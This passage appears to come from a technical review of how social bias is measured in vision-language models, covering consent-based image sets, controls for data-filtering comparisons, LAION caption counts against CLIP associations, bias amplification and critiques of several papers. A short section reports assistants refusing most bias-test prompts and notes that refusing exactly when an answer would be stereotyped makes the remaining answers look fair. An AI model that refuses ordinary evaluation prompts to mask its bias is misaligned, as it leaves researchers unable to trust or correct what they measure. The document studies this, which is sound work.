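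Collecting these photographs with consent had drawbacks. It cost about $10.75 per image, plus some $450,000 for checks, legal work and software. People also tend to be closer to the camera and nearer the centre than in web photographs, which probably makes them easier to recognise. The detailed labels also create very small groups. Combining age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone gives 1,234 groups with a median of nine images each. If a model had an 80% chance of being right about every image, there would be a 95% chance that at least one of a thousand nine-image groups scored 33% or lower by chance. Xiang and colleagues avoided the worst of this problem by comparing only groups with at least ten people and correcting for the number of comparisons.

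### Assistants that refuse to answer

Many tests require a model to guess something about a person, such as whether they are a CEO or a secretary, and recent assistants often refuse. In *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026) tried 300 prompts from each of four such tests. Depending on the test, GPT-5 refused 49% to 97% of the prompts and Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 81% to 100%. The remaining answers may not represent how the model treats people in general. If an assistant refuses whenever it would otherwise give a stereotyped answer, the rest of its answers will look fair.

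Hirota and colleagues instead attached a photograph as if it showed the user, and asked for something unrelated, such as a story about an imaginary person. None of the models refused. The researchers then compared, for example, the characters' occupations in stories for male and female users. They based their scores on total variation distance, which for two distributions $p$ and $q$ is

$$\text{TVD}(p,q)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_i|p_i-q_i|$$

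Hirota and colleagues measured how far the distribution of characters in models' stories was from an ideal equal distribution, and multiplied the distance by 100. For example, if 30% of characters in the stories for men are engineers, 10% are nurses and 60% have other jobs, and the figures for women are 20%, 20% and 60%, the distance is 0.1. Scores for gender ranged from 14 to 48 across 20 models. Stories for male users had more mechanics, and stories for female users had more nurses.

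Like MaxSkew, this distance can't be negative, so random differences between stories raise it. Randomly reassigning the photographs to the two groups would show by how much. The test also measures something different from the tests it replaces. An assistant might write the same stories for every user and still rate one job applicant above another because of a photograph. The test is still useful for detecting bias that refusals would otherwise hide.

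### What a comparison before and after filtering must hold fixed

To find out whether a filter changes a model's bias, researchers can train one model on the unfiltered pairs and another on the filtered pairs, then compare their bias. The comparison is informative only if little else differs between the two models.

**Test images.** Both models should be tested on the same images with the same labels. VisualBERT's results on COCO and Google Images show how much the choice of test set can matter. Neither training set should contain the test images or near-copies of them. Otherwise, a filter that happens to keep more of them will seem to improve the model. It is also best to use more than one test set, because a filter that favours images like those in COCO may improve results only on COCO.

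Researchers should test both models with the same prompts and list of possible labels. Choosing the prompts that work best for the unfiltered model would put the other model at a disadvantage. For assistants, researchers should also use the same rule for handling refusals from both models and report how often each model refuses for each group.

Filtering leaves fewer pairs, so models trained on the filtered and unfiltered data can't have both the same number of training steps and the same number of repetitions. DataComp-1B has 1.4 billion of CommonPool's 12.8 billion pairs. If both models train on 12.8 billion examples, the unfiltered model trains on each pair once and the filtered model trains on each pair about nine times. If each model goes through its data once, the filtered model gets only about a ninth of the training. A third model, trained for as long as the filtered one on 1.4 billion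 pairs drawn at random from CommonPool, would solve this because it would differ from the filtered model only in which pairs it learns from.

The encoders of the models being compared should also have the same size and design and process images at the same resolution. Smith and colleagues compared CLIP with DebiasCLIP, a version meant to be less biased, but the only available copy of DebiasCLIP divided images into smaller patches. MaxSkew@25 was 0.29 for DebiasCLIP and 0.27 for CLIP, and it is impossible to tell how much of the difference came from the patch size.

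**Random seeds.** A seed determines a model's starting weights and the order of its training examples, so two models trained on the same data can get different scores. With $n$ runs before filtering and $n$ after, and standard deviations $\sigma_b$ and $\sigma_a$ between runs, the standard error of the difference in mean scores is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_a^2}{n}}$$

Suppose three training runs without the filter give bias scores of 0.20, 0.23 and 0.26, and three with it give 0.18, 0.21 and 0.24. The mean falls by 0.02, but the standard error of that difference is also about 0.02, so there is no good evidence that the filter did anything. A researcher who trained only one model of each kind could have found anything from a fall of 0.08 to a rise of 0.04. Testing one trained model on several random selections of images doesn't show how much scores vary between training runs.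 Smith and colleagues, for example, drew their balanced set of COCO images five times, and the standard deviation of at most 0.01 in their skew scores reflects only the choice of images.

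## Matching counts in the training data with associations in the model

A model may associate nurses with women because the two often appear together in its training data. To check, researchers need counts from that data for the same words they test in the model. Most of the evidence concerns models trained on LAION, because OpenAI's training data isn't public.

### Seven occupations

In *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compiled So-B-IT, a list of 374 words that could cause harm if a model linked them to one group. The words cover subjects such as occupation, crime, health, religion and behaviour. The researchers put each word into a prompt such as "a photo of a nurse" and retrieved the 100 pictures most similar to the prompt from FairFace, a set of face photographs balanced by perceived gender and race. Because the pictures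 show only faces, the researchers attribute any skew to the model.

The researchers tested four models, including one trained on LAION-2B. More than half of the pictures that model retrieved for "homemaker" showed Indian women. The researchers also measured, in standard deviations, how much more similar a word was to one group's faces than to everyone else's. The crime word "terrorist" scored 1.05 for Middle Eastern people, while no crime word scored above 0.4 for white, Black, Latino or East Asian people.

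The paper reports that the same stereotypes are present in the training data, but it checked only seven occupations. For each one, the researchers found LAION-400M captions that contained the word and a gendered pronoun:

| Word | Images | Female pronouns |
|---|---|---|
| maid | 6,917 | 72% |
| nurse | 18,742 | 69% |
| housekeeper | 787 | 66% |
| assistant | 12,423 | 44% |
| farmer | 11,493 | 33% |
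| porter | 2,784 | 32% |
| CEO | 11,939 | 26% |

This is weak evidence of a general match between the data and the model. Hamidieh and colleagues chose words that the model already stereotyped, so the table can't show how often the two agree. A pronoun in a caption about a nurse may refer to the patient. The check also leaves out race, so it doesn't show where the association with "terrorist" came from.

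### Labelling 200 million people

Because alt-text often doesn't specify who is in a picture, Girrbach and colleagues labelled the images directly. They had downloaded 376 million images, about 91% of LAION-400M. Software drew a box around each person it detected, 277 million in total. The researchers discarded boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels became unreliable below that size. This left 200 million boxes in 108 million images.

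Three vision-language assistants first labeled a sample of 3 million boxes by gender, as male, female, mixed or unclear. The researchers then used 100,000 of these, mostly ones on which all three assistants agreed, to train a smaller classifier that could process the whole collection.

For race and ethnicity, they searched the alt-text for country names and ethnic terms, and took a million boxes for each of seven categories. They kept a box only if all three assistants chose the category the alt-text suggested, which happened for 34% of the boxes in the Black category but only 3% in the Latino category. They then trained a second classifier on a balanced selection.

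The classifiers were 97% accurate on gender and 87% accurate on race, but their accuracy on the whole collection is probably lower because the test boxes had gone through the same selection by agreement, which removes many of the hard cases.

A human check is more informative. Two people labelled 648 images chosen to cover all the categories. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

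$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of images on which two labellers agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. For race, kappa averaged 0.638 between the classifier and a person, and was 0.654 between the two people. If the seven categories and "unclear" were all equally common, these values would mean agreement on about 68% and 70% of images. The classifier therefore agrees with people nearly as well as they agree with each other, but many of its labels are open to dispute. For example, East Asian and Southeast Asian were often confused, as were white, Latino and Middle Eastern.

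The gender labels were more reliable. Human annotators never labelled someone female whom the classifier had labelled male, or the reverse. Most disagreements were about images that the annotators considered unclear or mixed. The classifier sometimes relied on clothing when most of the person was hidden, which could exaggerate stereotypes in the counts. For instance, if it assumes that anyone in a firefighter's helmet is a man, it will overestimate the share of male firefighters.

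### Who appears, and with which words

Men appear in 42% of the boxes and women in 35%, with the rest mixed or unclear. Among boxes labelled as one or the other, 55% show men, a representation bias of about 0.05 relative to equal shares, compared with about 0.17 for COCO. White people appear in about 28% of the boxes, four times as many as Black people, the next largest group. The classifier labelled more than half of the boxes unclear for race. It was more likely to give this label to white people than to others, so the true share of white people is probably higher. When Girrbach and colleagues applied the same classifiers to CC12M, they found a similar mix.

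Only 17% of the images with people show both men and women. Most therefore show only men or only women, which gives a model many opportunities to link words in the captions with one gender.

The researchers then searched the alt-text for 63 words related to crime, such as "burglar" and "fraud". They compared each group's share of the matching images with its share of all images, leaving out unclear and mixed cases:

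$$\Delta_g=\frac{p(g\mid\text{crime word})}{p(g)}-1$$

| Group | Change from expected share |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

These percentages are relative to each group's usual share, so they are hard to compare between groups of different sizes. A group that makes up 2% of images can triple its share, but one that makes up half of them can at most double it.

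A person can also appear with a crime word without being accused of a crime. The list includes "arrest" and "suspect", which could accompany a picture of a police officer, a lawyer or an actor, and "battery", which on a shopping site usually means a power source. CLIP may learn the association anyway, because its loss doesn't record whom a word describes.

The figure for Middle Eastern people may be too high for another reason. The race classifier learned from pictures whose alt-text mentioned the relevant countries, and if many of those pictures showed soldiers, it may have learned to treat a uniform as a sign that someone is Middle Eastern. Researchers could check this by labelling a sample of the images paired with crime words.

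Captions also differ in tone depending on who is pictured. Among non-neutral captions, a word-based sentiment score rated 33% as negative for images of men, 21% for women, and 40% for people perceived as Middle Eastern. Although captions for images of women were less often negative, a hate-speech detector gave them higher scores, and many of the highest-scoring captions were pornographic.

### How well the counts predict the model

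Girrbach and colleagues next tested whether such counts predict a model's gender associations. They used 356 words from So-B-IT and 2,261 social categories from a study of online images, all of which occur at least 100 times in LAION-400M's alt-text. For each category $c$, they found the images whose alt-text mentions it and that show only men or only women. They measured bias in the data as $x_c$, the share of these images that show women.

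The measure for CLIP, $d(c)$, is a version of the effect size $d$ for a single text. It is the category's mean similarity to photographs of women minus its mean similarity to photographs of men, in standard deviations. The photographs are known as probe images. The researchers then fitted a straight line that predicts $d(c)$ from $x_c$, and calculated the share of the variance that the line explains:

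$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_c\big(d(c)-\hat d(c)\big)^2}{\sum_c\big(d(c)-\bar d\big)^2}$$

Here $\hat d(c)$ is the line's prediction and $\bar d$ is the mean over all categories. For the social categories from the study of online images and a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M, $R^2$ was 0.71 with probe images from LAION-400M, 0.57 with a set of faces, and 0.64 with a set from CC3M. Results were similar for 12 CLIP models, but the fit was worse for the So-B-IT words, many of which are adjectives that also describe things other than people.

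The LAION photographs may fit better partly because their backgrounds can be linked to gender. The CLIP model had also trained on the collection these photographs came from, so some may have been paired in training with captions that mention the test categories.

The researchers also generated 742,000 pictures with two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. They kept the pictures that showed one person whose gender was clear, and measured bias as the share of women among them. Counts from LAION-400M predicted this share with an $R^2$ of 0.63 to 0.64, although Stable Diffusion was trained on subsets of the larger LAION-5B.

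### What "60–70% of gender bias" means

The paper summarises these results by stating that a linear fit predicts 60–70% of gender bias in CLIP and Stable Diffusion. This refers to how much of the variation between categories the line explains. It doesn't mean that 60–70% of the bias in any one category comes from the data, as an invented example shows:

| Category | Women in the data | Gap predicted by the line | Gap in the model |
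|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 80% | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Teacher | 60% | 0.16 | −0.20 |
| Farmer | 40% | −0.16 | 0.20 |
| Pilot | 20% | −0.48 | −0.60 |

The line has an $R^2$ of 0.64, but it predicts the wrong direction for teachers and farmers. If every gap in the model were 0.5 lower, the model would associate all the categories except nurses with men, and $R^2$ would still be 0.64. $R^2$ would also stay the same if every gap were twice as large, so it doesn't measure how biased a model is overall or whether the model exaggerates the bias in the data.

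Some of the variation also reflects what words mean. So-B-IT includes "actress" and "policeman", which a model should associate with gender. These words make it easier to fit a line, but few people would consider their association with gender a fault.

A straight line is not quite what theory predicts. If CLIP's scaled similarities equalled pointwise mutual information, the gap between women and men for a category, before standardisation, would be

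$$\ln\frac{x_c}{1-x_c}-\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

where $x$ is women's share of all the images that show only one gender. This changes fastest at the extremes. A fall in women's share from 50% to 20% lowers it by 1.4, and a further fall from 20% to 5% lowers it by another 1.6. Girrbach and colleagues did find that the categories most dominated by men had larger gaps than a straight line would suggest, though a curved fit raised $R^2$ by only one to three percentage points.

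They also found that when a category had equal numbers of men and women, CLIP tended to associate it with men. The formula predicts a slight lean towards women, because men are the majority overall and an evenly split category has a larger share of women than usual, so something other than direct counts must contribute.

One possible explanation for mismatches between the counts and the model's associations is indirect co-occurrence. Suppose "aviator" rarely appears with pictures of people, but often appears in the same captions as "pilot", which mostly appears with pictures of men. A model could then link "aviator" with men through "pilot", and a count for "aviator" alone would miss this. Girrbach and colleagues suggest modelling such links by passing each word's gender association on to the words it appears with, but leave this to future work.

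Errors in the gender labels, words with several meanings and an unrepresentative set of probe images would all lower $R^2$, even if the model had learned the counts exactly. Indirect links and exaggeration by the model therefore do not account for all of the remaining 30–40% of the variance.

The fit is also much weaker within narrow subjects. Among 59 crime words, the correlation between the counts and CLIP's associations was low, although nearly all the words leaned towards men in both. Counts can therefore be used to distinguish very male categories from very female ones, but they don't reliably predict which of two crime words CLIP associates more strongly with men.

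For race, the results were inconclusive because too few of the categories occurred often enough with people who were not white. LAION-400M links Middle Eastern people with crime words, and the model that Hamidieh and colleagues tested links them with "terrorist". The two findings are consistent, but they don't justify applying the 60–70% figure to race.

A good fit also doesn't identify which property of the data a model learned from. Counts from LAION-400M predicted the bias of Stable Diffusion about as well as that of CLIP models trained on LAION-400M, so counts from another web collection might predict bias in these models too. Repeating the regression with CC12M's counts would test this. To find out how changing a count affects a model, researchers have to retrain the model on altered data.

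### How often a concept appears, and how well a model recognises it

Counts can also predict a model's accuracy. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often 4,029 concepts, mostly objects, appeared in five datasets that included CC3M, CC12M and LAION-400M. They searched the captions for each concept, used an image tagger to find it in the pictures, and counted only the image-caption pairs in which it appeared in both.

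They compared these counts with the performance of 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators. On average, zero-shot accuracy rose in a straight line with the logarithm of a concept's frequency $f$:

$$\text{accuracy}\approx a+b\log_{10}f$$

If ten times as many examples raise accuracy by 10 percentage points, raising it by 20 points takes a hundred times as many. The formula also implies that losing 90% of a concept's examples lowers accuracy by the same number of points whether the concept started with a thousand examples or a million. But a rare concept starts with lower accuracy, so a filter that discards most of its examples can leave a model unable to recognise it.

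Udandarao and colleagues tested whether near-copies of test images in the training data alone explain why models do better on frequent concepts. They removed the 50 million images most similar to the test images from a collection of 200 million. Accuracy fell considerably, but models still did better on more frequent concepts. The same was true of models trained on 30 million synthetic image-text pairs with a different mix of concepts.

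These checks rule out some explanations, but frequent concepts may still be easier to recognise for other reasons. The wormsnake, one of the rarest concepts in the collections, is probably harder to tell from other snakes than a dog is from a car. The published plots also average over many concepts of similar frequency, so they don't show how much individual concepts vary.

More than two-thirds of the concepts were very rare in the collections. The researchers collected new test images for 290 of the rarest and tested 40 CLIP models on them. Accuracy was up to 20 points lower than on ImageNet, though the gap seemed to shrink for larger models.

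The collections also had similar concept frequencies, despite large differences in size and filtering. Correlations ranged from 0.63 between CC3M and LAION-400M to 0.97 between CC12M and a subset of YFCC100M. This similarity makes it hard to attribute a model's weakness to one collection, because counts from several collections would predict it.

Combinations of gender and context matter as well. *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025) tested CLIP on a subset of COCO with equal numbers of men and women. The gap in zero-shot accuracy between the two genders correlated with how strongly each was linked to the surrounding context, and these links were similar in COCO and LAION-2B. Balancing the number of men and women in the test images therefore doesn't remove an accuracy gap that depends on where they usually appear in the training data.

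### Whether models exaggerate their data

Before CLIP, researchers had studied whether a model's associations are stronger than those in its training data (bias amplification). In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) tested this on COCO with a model that predicted the objects in a picture and the gender of the person in it. They determined gender from the captions and left out pictures whose captions mentioned both a man and a woman.

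For an object $o$ and a gender $g$, let $c(o,g)$ be the number of pictures that contain both. The bias score is

$$b(o,g)=\frac{c(o,g)}{c(o,\text{man})+c(o,\text{woman})}$$

Amplification is the bias score in the model's predictions for new pictures minus the bias score in the training data, for whichever gender is more common with the object. Of the 66 objects tested, 86.6% appeared more often with men. Amplification averaged 0.036 overall and 0.081 for objects with a bias score above 0.7. For keyboards and computer mice, which already appeared more often with men, the score rose by over 0.10 in the predictions.

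A model can exaggerate its data in this way even if its probabilities are correct, as the captioner does when it describes every pilot seen from behind as a man. Zhao and colleagues' fix supports this explanation. They adjusted the model's choice of labels, without retraining it, so that the gender ratio for each object stayed close to the one in the training data. On COCO's test images, this reduced amplification by 47.5% and barely changed average precision.

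Their measure also combines two different effects. Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, separated them. With $A$ for a gender, $T$ for an object and hats for the model's predictions, the two differences are

$$P(\hat T\mid A)-P(T\mid A)\qquad\text{and}\qquad P(\hat A\mid T)-P(A\mid T)$$

The first kind of amplification is positive if the model predicts keyboards for men more often than men appear with them. The second is positive if the model predicts "man" too often when there is a keyboard. The sign is reversed for pairs that occur together less often than they would by chance. When Wang and Russakovsky removed visual evidence of gender, the first kind fell because the model had less information about gender to use in predicting objects. The second kind rose because the model had to guess gender from the objects. The older measure showed only an overall increase.

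Zhao, Andrews and Xiang (2022) showed in *Men Also Do Laundry* that averages can hide amplification too, because positive and negative scores can cancel. They also found that models exploit combinations of objects, such as a computer with a keyboard, that measures of single objects miss.

These studies compare one proportion with another. The same can be done for image generators but not for CLIP's $d$, which has no natural scale for comparison with a share of women. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), Seshadri, Singh and Elazar first compared Stable Diffusion's pictures of various occupations with all the training images whose captions named the occupation. The generator seemed to amplify gender bias by 12.6% on average.

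Seshadri and colleagues noticed that training captions describe occupations differently from their prompts. Suppose a collection has pictures of 80 male and 20 female mechanics, and 15 of the women's captions say "female mechanic" while all the other captions just say "mechanic". Of the 85 captions that don't state a gender, 94% accompany pictures of men. If a generator also showed men 94% of the time for the prompt "a photo of a mechanic", it would seem to exaggerate the male share of the data by 14 percentage points, even though it matched the captions most like the prompt. Seshadri and colleagues concluded that their first comparison could not show how much of the difference between the training data and the generated images came from the model.

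The same problem may affect the results of Girrbach and colleagues, who also counted every caption that contained a word. They found that Stable Diffusion tended to exaggerate gender imbalances in the data, but still produced mostly pictures of men for many categories in which the data contained mostly women. Exaggeration alone would have produced even more women in those categories. This pattern could arise if captions state women's gender more often than men's, and researchers could test that explanation by repeating the counts without captions that state a gender.

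## Comparing released models trained on different data

Developers have released hundreds of CLIP-type models, trained on collections that range from about ten million image-text pairs to more than ten billion. Comparing these models takes much less computing than training new ones. But each developer also chose the model's design, size and training time, so a difference between two released models may have nothing to do with their data.

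Three such comparisons reach conclusions that seem to conflict. In *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) link heavily filtered data to stronger social bias. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) conclude that filtered data makes models less dependent on misleading cues. Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025) say in the abstract of *Data Matters Most* that LAION data makes a model fairer on gender and less fair on race than OpenAI's data does. The studies measure different things, which explains part of the conflict, and some of their conclusions are stronger than their own figures support.

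### Which training data goes with stronger associations

Ghate and colleagues ran 26 embedding association tests, all concerning pleasantness, on 131 CLIP models trained on 26 datasets. One test compares photographs of women and men with 25 pleasant pictures, such as lakes and dogs, and 25 unpleasant ones, such as fires and injuries. The effect size $d$ is positive when the model's association matches the one usually found in people. People tend to rate flowers as more pleasant than insects, musical instruments than weapons, white Americans than Black Americans, the young than the old, and women than men.

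The researchers then fitted a regression to all 3,406 effect sizes:

$$d=\beta_0+\beta_{\text{data}}+\beta_{\text{architecture}}+\beta_1\log(\text{parameters})+\beta_2\log(\text{dataset size})+\text{adjustments for the type of test}$$

Each $\beta_{\text{data}}$ is the average difference between models trained on one family of datasets and models trained on CC12M. Ghate and colleagues chose CC12M as the baseline because it replaces people's names, which they expected to result in the least bias.

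| Training data | Coefficient relative to CC12M | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| DFN | 0.608 | 0.380 to 0.835 |
| CommonPool | 0.399 | 0.191 to 0.608 |
| WebLI | 0.387 | 0.149 to 0.625 |
| DataComp | 0.360 | 0.149 to 0.571 |
| OpenAI | 0.351 | 0.161 to 0.541 |
| LAION | 0.333 | 0.125 to 0.541 |
| MetaCLIP | 0.314 | 0.096 to 0.532 |
| YFCC15M | 0.233 | 0.025 to 0.441 |

DFN stands for Data Filtering Networks, models trained to select good image-text pairs, here from CommonPool. MetaCLIP imitates OpenAI's data by balancing web pairs across a list of concepts.

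No type of architecture had a significant effect at the 1% level, and neither did the number of parameters or the size of the dataset. Dataset size had a p-value of 0.037, so it would be significant at the more common 5% level. The regression leaves out how long each model trained.

Apart from DFN and YFCC15M, all the coefficients in the table are between 0.31 and 0.40, so the clearest result is that CC12M differs from the rest. The amount of filtering can't explain this, because CC12M was filtered with more rules than most of the others. Its missing names might explain it, because 8 of the 18 tests about people represent the groups by first names, and a model trained on CC12M has seen few of those. Such a model could have weak associations with names and still treat photographs of people no more equally than other models do.

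DFN has the largest coefficient, but its interval overlaps with CommonPool's. The overlap does not prove that the two are equal, since both intervals are for differences from CC12M. Ghate and colleagues do not report a direct test of DFN against CommonPool or DataComp.

#### Flowers and insects in a measure of social bias

Eight of the 26 tests are about flowers, insects, instruments and weapons. Few people would object to a model that associates flowers with pleasant pictures, and a model that recognises flowers well may do so more strongly. Ghate and colleagues' results suggest this, because effect sizes in every version of the non-human tests correlated with the models' average performance on 35 standard tasks, at between 0.44 and 0.82. For race and age, most correlations were not significant. When the test compared photographs of men and women with pleasant and unpleasant words, the correlation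 was −0.51, meaning that models that performed better tended to associate women with pleasantness less.

The regression gives each dataset one coefficient, which is roughly an average over all 26 tests. If DFN and CC12M differed only on the eight non-human tests, they would have to differ there by about $0.608\times 26/8=2.0$. That is implausible, because no effect size can exceed 2 and the non-human tests already average 1.3 to 1.5 across all models. Some of the tests about people must therefore contribute. But DFN's lead over CommonPool is only 0.21, which a difference of 0.7 on the non-human tests would be enough to produce. Fitting the regression to only the other 18 tests would show how much of the lead concerns people.

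Another problem is that the regression uses signed values of $d$. Effect sizes for age average 0.007 with a standard deviation of 0.743, so many models strongly favour the young and many others strongly favour the old. A model with an effect size of −0.8 on age lowers its dataset's coefficient, as if it were less biased than a model at zero. A dataset could therefore get a higher coefficient because its models are closer to neutral.

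#### What the CommonPool models trained on

DataComp has a slightly lower coefficient than CommonPool, the pool it was filtered from (0.360 against 0.399). This is only weak evidence against the idea that filtering strengthens bias, because most of the CommonPool models were also trained on filtered data.

Ghate and colleagues' appendix describes CommonPool's size and safety measures but doesn't distinguish its filtered and unfiltered versions. They used the models available in OpenCLIP, an open-source library of CLIP-type models. A reply in mikelee-dev's discussion thread *datasets for pretrained models* lists some of these models. For each of two pool sizes, it lists one model trained on the unfiltered pool and five trained on subsets chosen by different filters, such as CLIP score or caption length. LAION's models at the largest size also include one trained on unfiltered data, *CLIP-ViT-L-14-CommonPool.XL-s13B-b90K*,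 and one trained on data filtered by CLIP score, *CLIP-ViT-L-14-CommonPool.XL.clip-s13B-b90K*.

The study is good evidence that associations vary with training data, especially between CC12M and larger collections, but weak evidence that filtering makes models more prejudiced against people.

### The 25-point advantage of curated data

Sarridis and colleagues tested 194 models from OpenCLIP on two sets of images in which a cue can mislead the model. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the model decides whether a person has blond hair. The misleading cue is gender, because few of the blond people are men. In UrbanCars, the model decides whether a car is an urban type (compact, sports car or sedan) or a country type (truck, jeep or pickup). The misleading cues are the city or country background onto which the car was pasted and an added object, such as a traffic light or a cow. The two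 car types, two backgrounds and two kinds of object make eight groups, and the score is the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst.

Larger models were better at recognising objects but no better on UrbanCars. The number of parameters had a rank correlation of 0.68 with ImageNet accuracy, 0.48 with worst-group accuracy on CelebA and 0.05 with worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. The corresponding correlations for training dataset size were 0.59, 0.57 and 0.41.

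The researchers made 26 comparisons between models that differed only in the size of their image encoder. The larger model's accuracy was on average 2.6 points higher on ImageNet and 4.2 points lower on UrbanCars, but the effect on UrbanCars varied widely in size and direction. Three SigLIP 2 models of increasing size, all trained on WebLI at the same resolution, scored 82.4%, 34.4% and 50.4% on UrbanCars. Changing only the resolution raised one MetaCLIP 2 model's accuracy from 46.1% to 76.8% and lowered a larger one's from 52.0% to 31.2%. Because models trained on the same data can differ by 48 points, an average over a few models doesn't reliably measure the quality of the data.

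The paper's main claim about data relies on such averages. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, an extended version of DFN, averaged 78.7% on UrbanCars, and models trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B averaged 54.1%. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the 25-point gap to "curation alone", but there are several reasons to doubt this.

Models trained on other curated datasets of about the same size scored much lower than those trained on DFNDR-2B. Those trained on DFN-2B averaged 62.8%, about the same as the 62.2% for the more loosely filtered LAION-2B, and those trained on MetaCLIP2-2.5B averaged 49.7%. The DFNDR-2B models were also trained differently. Most seem to belong to one family, MobileCLIP2, which learns partly from other trained models. That family averages 80.1%, so its training method could explain the high score as well as its data could.

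CommonCrawl-2.5B may have been filtered. Hugging Face's *MetaCLIP model, huge-sized version, patch resolution 14* describes a model trained on 2.5 billion examples from Common Crawl and traces it to the paper that introduced MetaCLIP's curation method. The number of examples, encoder size and patch size match those of one model that Sarridis and colleagues list under CommonCrawl-2.5B. If they are the same model, the 25-point gap is between two curated datasets.

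#### CommonPool again

Sarridis and colleagues also describe CommonPool as unfiltered. Their averages for it don't match the unfiltered models that Gadre and colleagues trained, but they do match the average of those models and several filtered ones:

| Size of pool | ImageNet accuracy, unfiltered model | Average including filtered models | Sarridis and colleagues' figure for CommonPool |
|---|---|---|---|
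| 128 million pairs | 17.6% | 23.8% | 23.8% |
| 1.28 billion pairs | 45.9% | 54.0% | 54.0% |
| 12.8 billion pairs | 72.3% | 74.7% | 74.7% |

The middle column averages six models for each of the two smaller pools and three for the largest, leaving out the combined filter that produced DataComp-1B. The agreement is too close to be a coincidence, so the study has no separate average for unfiltered CommonPool data.

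Among CommonPool models, average scores on UrbanCars rose with dataset size up to about a billion pairs, but not beyond: 21.2% for a pool of 13 million pairs, 40.7% for 128 million, 62.0% for about a billion and 60.8% for 12.8 billion. The models from the smallest pool classified only 3.8% of ImageNet images correctly, so their poor results on UrbanCars partly reflect poor image recognition in general.

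#### What remains after matching

Sarridis and colleagues compared datasets within seven groups of models that share a family, resolution and patch size (the width in pixels of the squares into which the encoder divides an image). They report that curated and larger datasets tend to do better, but give the results only as a plot. Their comparison of patch sizes includes exact scores for CLIP models with the same encoder size.

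| Training data | UrbanCars, patch 16 | UrbanCars, patch 32 | CelebA, patch 16 | CelebA, patch 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaCLIP-400M | 71.2% | 54.4% | 70.3% | 70.8% |
| CommonCrawl-2.5B | 70.8% | 69.2% | 69.4% | 76.4% |
| LAION-2B | 67.2% | 66.0% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| LAION-400M | 66.4% | 52.0% | 77.4% | 81.9% |
| DataComp-1B | 61.2% | 70.4% | 75.6% | 72.2% |
| OpenAI-400M | 51.2% | 29.6% | 72.2% | 75.8% |

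With 16-pixel patches, the model trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B scores almost 10 points higher than the one trained on DataComp-1B, which is certainly curated. With 32-pixel patches, the two score about the same. CommonCrawl-2.5B's overall average is low because its three larger models scored 48.0%, 26.8% and 55.6%. Together with the two models in the table, they average 54.1%, the figure reported for the whole dataset. The matched scores don't include DFNDR-2B, so they are not evidence for the 25-point gap.

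The data still seems to matter. MetaCLIP-400M imitates OpenAI's collection and is the same size, but beats it by 20 and 25 points on UrbanCars. The ranking also depends on the cue, so a dataset that helps models ignore backgrounds doesn't necessarily help them ignore gender. MetaCLIP-400M is the best of the six on UrbanCars with small patches, but one of the two worst on CelebA, where the two LAION datasets lead at both patch sizes.

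#### How much UrbanCars says about backgrounds

UrbanCars has two possible answers, so random guessing would get about 50% in every group. Many models have a worst-group accuracy below that. They may be relying on the background, but they may also just give one answer more often. A model that ignored the background and called 90% of all cars "urban" would classify only 10% of the country cars correctly.

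The results for separate groups are more informative, because a general preference for one answer would affect images with typical and atypical surroundings alike. When both the background and the added object suited the car, accuracy correlated with model size at 0.52. When both conflicted with it, the correlation fell to 0.16. The correlations with dataset size were 0.53 and 0.54. This fits the researchers' explanation that larger models are better at using context, which helps only when the context is typical.

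UrbanCars is also artificial. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, argue that existing tests mostly contain the cues that mislead models trained on ImageNet, and may miss the cues that CLIP models learn from collections such as LAION. Their test, CounterAnimal, uses real photographs of animals, grouped by background. Repeating the dataset comparison on such photographs would show whether the rankings on UrbanCars hold for ordinary scenes.

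### OpenAI's data against LAION's

Al Sahili and colleagues made a smaller but more controlled comparison between CLIP models trained on OpenAI's 400 million pairs and OpenCLIP models trained on 400 million or 2 billion LAION pairs. Each model had a small or a large encoder, and all used the same contrastive loss. They tested the models on a balanced set of about 11,000 face photographs from FairFace and on PATA, which has about 5,000 images of people in scenes such as offices and laboratories.

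One of the paper's tests counts how often a model gives a person a crime-related label. The researchers measure skew as the relative difference in this rate between two groups. If a model gives such a label to 12% of Black men and 8% of white men, the skew is $0.12/0.08-1=0.5$. For race, they average the skew over all pairs of groups.

The abstract says that replacing OpenAI's data with LAION "improves gender fairness while increasing racial skew". The main table of results shows nearly the opposite for the crime labels:

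| Test images and encoder | Gender skew, OpenAI | Gender skew, LAION-400M | Race skew, OpenAI | Race skew, LAION-400M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace, small | 1.19 | 0.45 | 1.81 | 1.64 |
| FairFace, large | 0.23 | 2.18 | 5.28 | 2.76 |
| PATA, small | 1.09 | 1.86 | 3.59 | 0.69 |
| PATA, large | 0.20 | 3.10 | 1.54 | 2.18 |

Models trained on LAION data have higher gender skew in three of the four comparisons and lower race skew in three of the four. The paper's discussion also describes the LAION models as more gender-biased, which contradicts its abstract. Two later tables of differences are unreliable too, because one of them lists the same changes for OpenCLIP as for CLIP. Neither data source is consistently better on race in the paper's other tests, which use words for warmth and competence.

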